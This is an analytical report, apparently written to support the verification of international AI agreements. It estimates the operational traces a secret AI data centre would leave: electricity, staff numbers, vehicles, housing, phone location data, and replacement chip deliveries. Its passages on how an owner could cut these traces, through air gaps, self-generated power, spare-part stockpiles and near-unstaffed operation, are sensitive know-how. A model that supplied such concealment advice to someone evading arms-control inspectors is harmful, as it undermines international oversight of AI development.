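# Operational signs of a secret AI compute facility: staff, deliveries, replacement chips and network links as evidence

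## What does a finished compute facility still need from outside?

An AI compute facility, or AI data centre, is a building or group of buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. A facility is secret if its owner conceals its existence or purpose. Foreign governments, treaty inspectors, journalists and others with reason to look for one can search for two kinds of evidence. Construction-phase signatures are observable traces of building the site, such as excavation, cranes or equipment arriving. Operational signatures are observable traces of running the finished site, such as technicians driving to work.

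Suppose nobody noticed the construction, and from the road the finished site could be a warehouse or a factory. An observer then has to ask what still goes in and out every week, how much of it, and who could notice.

A facility's outside needs matter because the international limits on AI development that several groups of researchers have proposed would fail if a party could run an undeclared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. No government or research group appears to have publicly confirmed a hidden cluster on the scale of those that train the most capable models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the methods for finding such sites and names no confirmed case, though it does not rule one out. Estimates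 of the signs a hidden cluster would show therefore have to start from declared data centres, whose owners had no reason to keep their traffic low.

### Inside the building

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals the capacity of one H100, an accelerator made by the American firm NVIDIA. NVIDIA sells a server that holds eight H100s, two ordinary processors, 32 memory modules, ten solid-state drives, network cards and six power supplies. It is 36 cm high and weighs 130 kg. Technicians mount the servers in racks, and NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* recommends no more than four per rack because of heat. Switches and cables connect the racks into a network, a cooling plant carries the heat outdoors, and a chain of transformers and distribution units supplies the electricity.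 NVIDIA also requires battery and generator backup for every power feed.

What a cluster needs from outside depends on the work it does. Training a model at a single site requires little outside network capacity but depends heavily on repair staff. Training splits one calculation across thousands of accelerators, which must repeatedly exchange results before they can continue. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, noted in 2024 that the accelerators generally have to be close together for this. Most of the traffic therefore stays inside the building. NVIDIA warns that when one server fails, the whole job stops on all the others. Operators can save the state of a run at intervals and resume from the last saved point, but someone still has to repair or replace the broken server.

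Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. A small group of accelerators can do this on its own, so a failure interrupts less of the work. Because the requests come from users elsewhere, the link to them must stay open as long as the service runs, but it can have low bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors limit the outside connection of a group of, say, 128 chips to a rate high enough for text answers but too low for the data that chips exchange during training.

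Scher and Thiergart also describe spreading training across twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which could together do the work of one with 100,000, though less efficiently. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would need fewer staff and deliveries than the single large site. But training traffic that would have stayed inside the large site would run over long-distance links.

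### A reference facility of 100,000 accelerators

A worked example makes the traces countable. The reference facility holds 100,000 H100 accelerators, takes two years to build and runs for five. At eight accelerators to a server and four servers to a rack, it contains 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks. NVIDIA rates the server at 10.2 kW at most, and 12,500 × 10.2 kW comes to 127.5 MW. Scher and Thiergart give the same figure, rounded to 130 MW. (NVIDIA's specification is not quite consistent. Its heat output for the same server converts to 11.3 kW, which is more than the maximum electrical input and so cannot be right alongside it.)

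That sum covers only the servers. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* puts the typical consumption of the board that carries the eight accelerators at 5,600 W, or 700 W per chip, so the chips account for just over half of the server's power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) multiplies chip power by 2.03 to allow for processors, switches and storage, and then by 1.10, its 2025 figure for AI data centres, to allow for cooling and other building loads. For the reference facility this gives 70 MW for the chips, 142 MW for all the computing equipment and 156 MW for the site. SemiAnalysis estimated more than 150 MW for a cluster of this size, and its figure of 1.59 terawatt-hours a year equals a steady draw of about 180 MW.

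These are mostly figures for peak load or capacity, and actual consumption is usually lower. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity and the overhead for cooling and other infrastructure at 20–50%, well above the 10% that Pilz and colleagues assume. SemiAnalysis puts utilisation above 80% for AI training. Combining the lowest and highest assumptions from Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues gives an average load of 95 to 170 MW. The round figure of 130 MW is near the middle of that range and is a reasonable approximation of a busy site's load.

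The reference facility is large by industrial standards but modest by those of AI in 2026. These are the leading sites in Epoch AI's listing. "IT power" means the power of the computing equipment without cooling, and the last column is the ratio of the two before it.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
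| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Reference facility | about 130 (servers only) | 100,000 | 1.28 |

In March 2025 the leading system was the first Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues put at 200,000 chips and 300 MW. The reference facility would have been half that size, and it has about an eleventh of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At Abilene's ratio in the last column, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 80 MW. A given amount of computing uses less electricity and gives off less heat with each generation of chips, which makes it harder to detect by either.

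### What keeps crossing the fence

Seven flows continue after the builders leave.

| Flow | Why it continues | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Technicians, plant engineers and guards work in shifts | Satellites and road sensors (vehicles), phone operators, neighbours, the staff themselves |
| Replacement hardware | Accelerators, drives, power supplies and cables fail | Suppliers, customs officers, freight firms, road sensors |
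| Coolant and water | Cooling towers lose water to evaporation; closed loops need topping up and treatment | Water utility, chemical suppliers, road sensors if tankers deliver |
| Fuel | Generators need test runs; a site off the grid needs fuel for its whole load | Fuel suppliers, road sensors, satellites (tanks, exhaust) |
| Data | Users send requests; operators move models and data sets | Network operators, signals intelligence agencies |
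| Electricity | The computing load runs day and night | Utility or grid operator |
| Waste heat | Almost all the electricity ends up as heat | Satellites and aircraft with infrared sensors, staff |

The first two flows, together with regular deliveries of water and fuel, make up a site's pattern of life, which is the routine movement of people and vehicles observed over weeks or months. A single photograph of a car park is weak evidence, but sixty taken on different days and at different hours can show a night shift or a lorry that comes every Tuesday.

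Those who can observe what flows into and out of a facility may not be free to report it. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by what they require. A state can use satellites on its own, but it needs access to the airspace to use aircraft and the utility's cooperation to monitor power consumption. These requirements matter most when a government owns the site, because its own utility, water company and network operator hold the best records of electricity, water and data, and are also the bodies it can most easily order to keep quiet. The remaining sources are satellites, foreign suppliers and insiders, though insiders are uncertain. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but that their effect depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

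Even a cooperative utility would have difficulty identifying an AI facility from its electricity use alone. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's load as typically high and flat, with little difference between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills can have much the same pattern. They report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A flat load of 130 MW is therefore unusual but not unique to AI.

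More frequent power measurements could distinguish some of these cases. In a training run, all the accelerators calculate and pause in step, so the facility's power draw rises and falls sharply with them. SemiAnalysis reproduces a Google Cloud chart in which these swings reach about 15 MW at an AI data centre, compared with 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data centre. Some last only milliseconds. An hourly meter averages the swings out, so the utility would need faster instruments and a reason to install them for that customer.

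A site may also generate its own power rather than buy it from a utility. Scher and Thiergart conclude that covertly generating enough for a large cluster may be possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Outside records would then not show the site's electricity supply, but its waste heat would be unchanged.

Replacement hardware reflects the size of the cluster more directly than anything else the facility needs from outside. The reference facility's servers contain 75,000 power supplies, 125,000 solid-state drives and 400,000 memory modules in addition to the 100,000 accelerators. NVIDIA tells customers to replace a failed power supply immediately, even though the server has two more than it needs. According to SemiAnalysis, components in large clusters fail most in the network. A stock of spare parts on site can postpone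 deliveries until it runs out.

### What a trace is worth

Most of these traces also appear at ordinary sites, so an observer has to know how rare a trace is as well as how large. Two quantities express this. The base rate is how common hidden facilities are among the sites an observer might examine. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a trace appears at a hidden facility than at an ordinary site.

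Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose there are 1,000 and one is a hidden AI cluster. Suppose also that some sign, such as frequent deliveries of server parts under guard, appears at 80% of hidden clusters and 4% of ordinary data centres. These percentages are invented for the example, and they give a likelihood ratio of 80 / 4 = 20. An observer who checks all 1,000 sites should expect to find the sign at about 40 ordinary ones, and has an 80% chance of finding it at the hidden one. The chance that a site with the sign is the hidden cluster is therefore 0.8 / 40.8, or about 2%, up from 0.1% before the sign was seen, so the sign is still probably a false alarm. A second, independent sign with the same ratio raises the chance to 29%, and a third to 89%.

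The result depends on which sites are on the list. The estimate covers only facilities labelled as data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it probably misses many corporate and Chinese ones. A hidden cluster may well be recorded as a factory or a military base. If the list of candidates grows to 10,000 buildings and the ratios stay the same, the result for three independent signs falls from 89% to 44%.

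Independent evidence is hard to get because one activity can produce several signs. When technicians work a night shift, their cars appear at the gate and their phones connect to the nearest mast. An observer who multiplies the likelihood ratios for these two signs as if they were independent counts the same technicians twice.

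## How many people run it, and where would they live?

Technicians are only part of the staff. Microsoft's (2025) fact sheet on its Wisconsin sites lists managers, IT operations staff, mechanical and electrical engineers, building maintenance workers and security contractors. Meta's plans for Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana, add safety workers and kitchen staff, according to ConstructConnect, a construction news service. Neither list gives a headcount for each role, so an estimate has to start from the work that needs doing.

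Some of that work goes on day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks covers 1,800 of them. The other seven weeks go to holidays, illness and training. Keeping one person at a post around the clock therefore takes about five people (8,760 / 1,800 = 4.9).

The table below applies this to the reference facility. The number of posts is an assumption, set about as low as seems workable for 12,500 servers with their own power and cooling plant.

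| Role | Posts filled at every hour | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and network technicians | 4 | 20 |
| Electrical engineers and electricians | 2 | 10 |
| Cooling engineers | 2 | 10 |
| Security guards | 2 | 10 |
| Shift manager | 1 | 5 |
| Day staff (site managers, stores, cleaning, catering) | none | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 70 |

On a weekday, this site would have about 26 people by day and 11 at night. A secret site would probably employ more than ten guards.

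### Headcounts at real sites

The best staffing figure comes from Fairwater, Microsoft's AI campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, because its first building is already running. Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 550 full-time employees on site in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, which gives 149 staff per 100 MW of IT power. With cooling and other overheads included, the figure would be roughly 100 to 124 per 100 MW of site power.

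Only forecasts are available for other large sites. Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) cites Oracle's figure of 1,000 long-term jobs at Stargate Abilene. Oracle (2025) forecast more than 1,500 at a Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which will generate its own power from gas. A state announcement, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, gives about 1,000 for Hyperion.

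The closest match to the reference facility is the first phase of Colossus, the Memphis cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). In December 2024, the head of the local chamber of commerce told the television station WREG that the site was "ramping up to about 320 jobs", all of them permanent. Colossus had 100,000 accelerators that month (KSL, *Musk's xAI plans massive expansion of AI supercomputer in Memphis*).

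| Site | Builders at peak | Operating staff | IT power (MW) | Operating staff per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first building | over 3,000 | 550 (actual) | 369 | 149 |
| Fairwater, two buildings | not given | 800 (forecast) | 737 | 109 |
| Stargate Abilene | up to 9,000 | 1,000 (forecast) | 824 | 121 |
| Stargate New Mexico | over 2,500 | 1,500 (forecast) | 1,750 | 86 |
| Hyperion, full plan | 7,500 | 1,000 (forecast) | 5,000 | 20 |
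| Colossus, first phase | not given | 320 (forecast) | about 130 | 246 |

Hyperion's ratio of 20 staff per 100 MW is far below the others. It assumes 1,000 jobs at the finished 5 GW campus, and KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reports that Meta expects to reach that number only by 2036. A campus of that size can share one gatehouse and one control room among many buildings, which a small site cannot do. The same ratio would give the reference facility 26 people, enough to cover five posts around the clock.

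Forecasts made before a site opens are also unreliable. BizTimes reported an early plan for Mount Pleasant that had 200 employees in the first phase. That is well under half the number now working there, though Microsoft has since changed the project. For Abilene, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guarantee of only 57 jobs, while one of the developers expected more than 100. Construction Owners, a trade publication, gave about 300, and Oracle's figure is now 1,000. Some of these numbers cover a single phase and others the whole campus. A developer seeking a tax break also has reason to promise many jobs but guarantee few.

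Three cases for the reference facility follow from this:

- **Low: 70 people.** This is the minimum crew worked out above. The early forecast of 100 jobs for Abilene's first two buildings, which have 206 MW of IT power, would scale to a similar number, 63.
- **Middle: 190 people.** This is Fairwater's ratio applied to 130 MW.
- **High: 320 people.** This is the Memphis forecast, unscaled.

The middle case deserves the most weight because it is based on a count of people at a working site. It also agrees with the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate that a typical data centre provides fewer than 200 local jobs, reported in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026).

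Newer chips reduce these staff numbers. Fairwater's first building has the computing capacity of 446,000 H100s, so it employs about 123 people per 100,000 H100-equivalents. Splitting the cluster increases the staff needed. If the owner spread it over twenty sites and each needed only four posts filled at all hours, the cluster would need 20 people per site, or 400 in total. Each site would be easier to miss, but about twice as many people would know about at least one of them.

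### Builders and operators compared

Building a data centre takes many more people than running it. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) gives more than 4,000 builders at peak and about 300 permanent staff for Meta's site in El Paso, and 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones for Amazon's in north-west Louisiana. Scaling the peak construction workforces at Fairwater and Abilene to the reference facility implies 1,100 to 1,400 builders, or six to seven for every operator in the middle case.

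The difference in total labour is smaller, because the operators stay for five years. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), an Oracle statement, reports nearly 20 million worker hours up to June 2026. Scaled from 824 MW to 130 MW, that is about 3.2 million hours. Over five years the middle-case staff would work 190 × 1,800 × 5 = 1.7 million hours, and the high-case staff 2.9 million. An observer who arrives after the builders have left has missed the busiest months, but between a third and a half of the total hours are still to come.

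More people pass through a site over time than work there on any one day. Microsoft says nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to Fairwater over two years, but its *Made in Wisconsin* gives a daily peak of just over 3,000. A daily headcount therefore understates how many people have seen the inside, and so the chance that one of them talks.

### Why the researchers can be elsewhere

These headcounts need not include the people who design and train the models, because a researcher can start a training run over a network and watch the results from another city. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. When xAI was setting up in Memphis in 2024, most of its 37 job openings were in California, according to Michigan Public (2024).

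Researchers need a data link to work remotely. If the owner cuts the site off from all outside networks (an air gap), the researchers have to work on site, or someone has to carry instructions and results in and out. An air gap removes network traffic that an observer might have detected, but it can add dozens of commuters with unusual backgrounds, such as machine-learning researchers who have stopped publishing.

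### Cars, homes and shops

Parked cars already help analysts judge whether a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* cites rows of neatly parked cars in September 2025 as one sign that the first building was complete. In March 2026 Buildings 3 and 4 also looked finished from above, but they had fewer cars beside them than Buildings 1 and 2, so Epoch concluded that they were probably not fully running. A month later Oracle announced that 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of the first two buildings alone.

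Those analysts knew they were looking at a data centre, and the same cars would be much weaker evidence at an unidentified site. BizTimes reported that the early plan for Mount Pleasant put 330 of 460 staff on the first shift and 130 on the second. With the same split, the middle case would put at most 135 cars outside the reference facility by day and 55 in the evening, if everyone drove alone. Many warehouses and small factories have similar numbers of cars outside. Staff trips also add to road traffic, though few would stand out from other commuting.

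Housing is a stronger sign while a site is under construction. Texas Public Radio reported that average rent in Abilene, a city of about 125,000 people, had risen by nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month. More than 100 incoming students at Abilene Christian University had nowhere to live, and the university blamed landlords who had sold or converted student homes. People the station interviewed linked the shortage to the data centre, but the city, which has three universities and an air force base, was already short of housing.

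Construction also affects local wages and trade. TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians* cites an Abilene contractor who paid about $20 an hour when data centre jobs offered $35. Texas homebuilders reported delays of up to two months. Goldman (2026) describes a Louisiana catering firm that prepared over 1,600 tacos for Hyperion's construction workers, and Meta's *One Year In* (2025) mentions dozens of local vendors who supply daily meals. Sales tax receipts in Richland Parish, where Hyperion is located, rose enough to help pay for $50,000 teacher bonuses, according to Louisiana Economic Development.

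Most of these effects should fade when the builders leave. Abilene had up to 9,000 builders, one for every 14 residents. The reference facility's 190 operators would be one for every 660, too few to affect rents. In a place like Richland Parish, with 20,000 residents, they would be about 1% of the population, and a local estate agent or head teacher might notice 190 new households, though an outsider relying on published statistics probably would not.

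Staff at a remote site would have no existing town to live in. Even the low case needs beds for 70 people, or a regular bus or flight, and families would also need a school and a shop. Satellites can photograph new apartment blocks beside an industrial building with no other employer nearby, and analysts have studied housing of this kind at Kangson, a suspected uranium enrichment site in North Korea. Such housing is ambiguous evidence, since mines, power stations and military bases need it too, but it helps observers estimate how many people work at the site.

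### Job advertisements and phones

Companies recruit publicly for declared sites. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, found at least 35 openings for technicians on Oracle's job site for Abilene, as well as openings for three site leads and a physical security manager. SpaceXAI's *Manager, Data Center Facilities* (2026), an advertisement for a job in Memphis, describes the workplace as an AI training campus and names Colossus. An observer could learn the location, purpose and approximate staffing of such a site from job advertisements alone.

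The owner of a secret site would presumably not advertise like this, so the absence of advertisements is poor evidence that no site exists. Staff may still describe their work on professional networks. *Imported talent, local pollution*, an article in Oligarch Watch, a newsletter critical of Musk, identified 99 apparent employees at xAI's Memphis site from LinkedIn profiles and other online sources. The chamber of commerce had promised 500. Either xAI had hired far fewer people than promised or most of its staff could not be found this way. If the true number was 320, the search found about a third of them, even though xAI had no reason to hide them.

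Location data from phones and fitness trackers can expose people who never mention their employer. In November 2017 Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' combined routes, without names. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers had recorded their exercise in places where hardly anyone else used the app. The Pentagon responded that August by banning its personnel from using location features in operational areas.

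Later cases exposed more about individuals. In July 2018 the investigative groups Bellingcat and De Correspondent showed that outsiders could use Polar's fitness app to identify people who exercised at military and intelligence sites and find their homes. In January 2025 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that submarine crews' activity on Strava revealed the dates of nuclear patrols. Commercial phone data carries a similar risk, because many apps pass their users' locations to brokers, who sell them. In 2024 WIRED, Bayerischer Rundfunk and Netzpolitik.org used a broker's data to follow phones between American bases in Germany and private homes.

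If one in twenty of the 190 staff in the middle case recorded their runs publicly, that would be nine or ten people. At a remote site, tracks from a few of them could be enough to make the location stand out on a map, but near a city they would be lost among thousands of others. Location data also cannot show what a building is for. The known cases mostly involve bases that were already public, so they are better evidence that staff break device rules than that an observer could find an unknown site without knowing where to look. A government hiding a cluster on its own territory could also enforce a ban on phones and watches more strictly than an army abroad.

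### Running with fewer people

The low case assumes that people repair whatever breaks. Engineers call a data centre "lights out" if it runs with nobody on site. The best-documented test of this is Microsoft's Project Natick. In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel cylinder 12.2 m long to the seabed, 36 m deep, off Orkney in Scotland. According to Microsoft's project page, it held 864 servers in 12 racks, drew 240 kW from the local grid and could run for up to five years without maintenance. Dry nitrogen replaced the air inside, and seawater cooled the servers.

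Microsoft retrieved the cylinder in July 2020 and reported that its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. TechRadar reports six failures among 855 servers under water (0.7%) and eight among 135 on land (5.9%). (Microsoft gives the underwater total as 864, and neither source explains the difference.) With so few failures, it is fairly clear that the servers failed less often under water, but the true rate on land could be anywhere from about three to more than twenty times higher.

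The cause is uncertain too. The Natick team suspected that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and that having no people there to bump components also helped. In Microsoft's account of the retrieval, the operator of a lights-out centre would take the few broken servers offline and replace all the servers about every five years.

The reference facility is also planned to run for five years. The test ran for 25 months, so the underwater failure rate was about 0.33% a year and the land rate 2.8%. If nobody repaired the reference facility's 12,500 servers, it would lose about 200 of them in five years at the underwater rate and about 1,700 at the land rate, and either loss might be tolerable.

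AI servers are much harder to leave unattended, however. Natick's servers drew under 300 W each, while a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW and has far more parts under heat stress. Natick also ran separate cloud tasks, whereas the servers in a training run depend on one another. If one breaks, software can restart the run without it, as long as enough spare servers remain.

The undersea design would not hide a large cluster either. At 240 kW per cylinder, it would take about 540 cylinders to match the reference facility's 130 MW. Microsoft needed calm seas, a gantry barge and a full day to lower one, and another day to raise it. The company has since ended the project. Data Center Dynamics quoted Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data centre division, as saying that the experiment worked but that she was not building undersea centres anywhere. Experts told ITPro (*Microsoft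 scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*) that the approach had never been a practical option for businesses. Chinese firms have gone further. Beijing-based Highlander lowered its first commercial module off the island of Hainan in 2023. These modules have support on shore and openly announced locations, so they are weak evidence for what a secret operator could do.

Robots could also replace some of the technicians, though Walsh described Microsoft's interest in robotics mainly as a way to move very heavy servers and added that "we need people" (Williams, 2024). Even if robots did all the hardware repairs, the low case would fall only from 70 people to 50, because the site would still need guards, electricians and cooling engineers. To go much lower, the owner would have to monitor the power and cooling plant remotely and send crews when something broke.

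A site run that way would have no night shift and an almost empty car park. Crews would arrive irregularly, perhaps a dozen people for two days each month, and occasional satellite images could easily miss them. The building would still draw 130 MW. A smelter or chip factory with that load normally employs hundreds or thousands of people, so an observer who knew the power draw could rule out most heavy industry because the site has so few staff. They could not rule out a cryptocurrency mine, which can also use a lot of power with very few people.

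## How many accelerators fail, and how many replacements must arrive?

Repair crews need replacement parts, and accelerators make up most of a server's cost. Published failure rates for accelerators range from under 1% a year to more than ten failures per chip per year, mostly because the word "failure" is used for four different events.

An interruption stops a running job. The cause can be a faulty accelerator, a loose cable or a software bug. A cleared fault is an error that disappears after someone resets the accelerator or restarts its server. In a repair, a technician removes the accelerator, and the same unit goes back to work once it is fixed. In a replacement, a different unit permanently takes its place. Only replacements use up accelerators. Repairs at an outside workshop cause traffic in both directions, while interruptions and cleared faults cause none.

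### From a memory error to a new chip

An accelerator can go through several of these stages before anyone orders another. When an H100 finds a memory error that it cannot correct, it swaps the faulty row for a spare at the next reset. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* (return merchandise authorisation, the procedure for sending back faulty products) lists three cases in which this no longer works: eight rows in the same bank of memory have already been swapped and another fails, a swapped row fails again, or the chip has made 512 swaps in all. The chip then sets a flag, and its owner has grounds to request a replacement.

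Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, traced this sequence on Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They collected error logs from every server and counted repeats of an error on the same chip within five seconds as one. Delta's 608 H100s, each packaged with an ordinary processor, had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 146 days. The swap succeeded in 16 cases and failed in eight, and the staff replaced two H100s. After one error, the server was out of service for 19 hours while the operators let its other work finish and then reset it, but the repair needed no new part.

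Delta also has 448 A100s, the generation before the H100. They logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days. Staff replaced four chips that would no longer start, about one for every 3,700 errors.

Published work rarely counts actual replacements, so these six units are valuable evidence. They imply annual replacement rates of 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. With so few cases, allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be between 0.1% and 0.9% for the A100s and between 0.1% and 3% for the H100s. Delta's A100s also averaged only 51% utilisation and its H100s 41%, whereas SemiAnalysis expects more than 80% in AI training. Delta's engineers noticed that one common type of A100 error occurred mostly under heavy machine-learning loads, so a training cluster could well wear out its chips faster.

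### Where the 9% figure comes from

People often quote a much higher rate for H100s, about 9% a year. It comes from the training of Llama 3, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the run on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected stops, one every three hours, and attributes 78% of them to hardware.

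The breakdown that produces the 9% appears in a reader discussion under 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, which lists 148 stops due to faulty accelerators and 72 due to their memory. The calculation is:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 / 54 = 9.1% a year

The memory count agrees with the 17.2% share in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, but that paper puts the accelerator share of stops at 30.1%, while 148 of 419 is 35.3%. Using the lower share would make the annual figure 8.2%, so the discrepancy matters little.

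More importantly, the 9% counts interruptions, not replacements. One bad chip can stop a job several times before anyone finds it, and a reset clears many faults, as it did at Delta.

The figure is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling. The same discussion lists another 48 stops caused by other parts of the accelerator, such as its on-chip memory and temperature sensors, and including them would raise the total to 11%. The count leaves out chips that staff removed before those chips could stop a job. A supplier might also exchange the whole board of eight accelerators when one fails.

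### Newer and larger counts

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring training job with about 32,000 accelerators, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. Memory faults caused 22.9% of the interruptions, and faults in the accelerators' computing circuits caused 7.4%. With eight accelerators to a server, these two kinds of fault occurred at an annual rate of 3.2% per accelerator, compared with 9% for Llama 3 by the same calculation.

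Part of the improvement came from the operators isolating malfunctioning accelerators early. An isolated chip no longer causes interruptions but may still need replacing, so replacements could have fallen less than interruptions. But the operators traced 37 interruptions in one category to seven servers, so there can be several times as many interruptions as faulty machines.

Memory was the main cause of interruptions in this job and the reason for both H100 replacements at Delta. The H100s there had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the A100s, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to the H100's larger memory. Because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, operators usually have to replace the whole accelerator when its memory wears out.

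Other operators count different kinds of events as failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 38,236 "explicit" failures in three months on 9,600 accelerators under ByteRobust, a fault-recovery system from the Chinese company ByteDance. That is 16 per accelerator per year. If each had required a new chip, ByteDance would have replaced the equivalent of the whole cluster every three to four weeks. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* mentions one to two GPU failures a week on the 384 accelerators that trained BLOOM, an earlier model.

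The table shows how far the rate depends on the event. All figures are annualised.

| Cluster | Event | Events per 100 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 accelerators | Explicit failures | about 1,600 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | Critical errors | about 1,350 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Critical errors | about 750 |
| BLOOM, 384 accelerators | GPU failures | 14–27 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions | 17 |
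| 2026 job, about 32,000 accelerators | Interruptions | 10 |
| Llama 3 | Interruptions due to accelerators or their memory | 9 |
| 2026 job | Interruptions due to accelerators or their memory | 3 |
| Delta, H100s | Replacements | 0.8 |
| Delta, A100s | Replacements | 0.4 |

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on IBM's Vela and Blue Vela clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If the percentages refer to servers, the reference facility would have 250 to 625 broken servers a month. That count would cover every kind of part, including drives, fans and cables, so it is not comparable with the accelerator rates in the table. The need for vendor repairs does suggest that a vendor would hear about many of the breakdowns.

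Counting maintenance tickets also overstates the number of hardware faults. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses tickets from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 accelerators. Hardware faults accounted for 41% of the tickets, software for 46% and the building or its environment for 13%. The paper also describes software that predicts four types of accelerator fault. For the faults it catches, the median warning comes 17 to 36 hours ahead, which is enough time to move a job to another server but not to get a replacement chip from abroad.

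Interruptions are also becoming less work for staff. In a cluster of about 2,000 new accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), operators restarted interrupted jobs by hand in March 2025, taking 2.52 hours on average. By July, automated recovery had cut this to less than ten minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure every 30 minutes. Scaling up Llama 3's rate gives the same figure. At the 2026 job's rate, there would be a failure every 50 minutes, or about 10,500 a year. The reference facility could have that many interruptions and still need only 1,000 new accelerators.

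This evidence best supports an annual replacement rate of 1% to 3% for an H100 cluster under heavy load. Delta's 0.8% comes from lightly used chips, and the 2026 job would need a 3% rate if every interruption due to an accelerator required a replacement. A cautious high estimate is 9%.

### From a rate to a lorry

The number of replacements is the number of installed units multiplied by the annual replacement rate:

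replacements per year = N × r

For the reference facility, N is 100,000. The traffic estimates assume that each packed accelerator takes up a box of 40 × 40 × 25 cm. A standard European pallet of 120 × 80 cm, stacked 1.5 m high, then holds 36 of them, and a large articulated lorry holds 33 pallets. The last column assumes that the owner replaces the entire server whenever one of its accelerators fails, and that a pallet holds two servers.

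| Annual replacement rate | Accelerators a year | Accelerators a week | Pallets a year | Lorry-loads a year | Lorry-loads a year, whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 19 | 28 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 58 | 83 | 2.5 | 45 |
| 9% | 9,000 | 173 | 250 | 7.6 | 136 |

The box sizes are guesses, but doubling them would change little. Even at a 9% failure rate, eight lorries a year could carry all the replacement accelerators, or a van could bring them weekly. Nobody watching the gate would notice these deliveries among the cars of 190 staff. Replacing whole servers at the highest failure rate would bring two or three lorries a week. A patient observer might notice those, but this would be a very wasteful way to run the site.

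### Running without deliveries

An owner who wants no replacement accelerators to arrive can buy a spares stock at the start or let the cluster shrink.

The stock has to cover N × r × t accelerators, where t is the number of years. For five years that is 5,000, 15,000 or 45,000 at the three rates. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* gives a price of about $190,000 for an H100 server, which is $23,750 per accelerator. With storage, networking and other items, its total is $250,000 per server, so the reference facility costs about $3.1 billion to equip.

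If a share r of the working accelerators fails each year and none are replaced, the share still working after t years is (1 − r)^t. The share of computing lost over the whole period is smaller than the share of chips that have failed by the end, because those chips worked until they failed.

| Annual replacement rate | Spares for five years | Cost of spares | Accelerators left after five years without spares | Computing lost over five years |
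|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | $119 million | 95,100 | 2.5% |
| 3% | 15,000 | $356 million | 85,900 | 7% |
| 9% | 45,000 | $1.07 billion | 62,400 | 20% |

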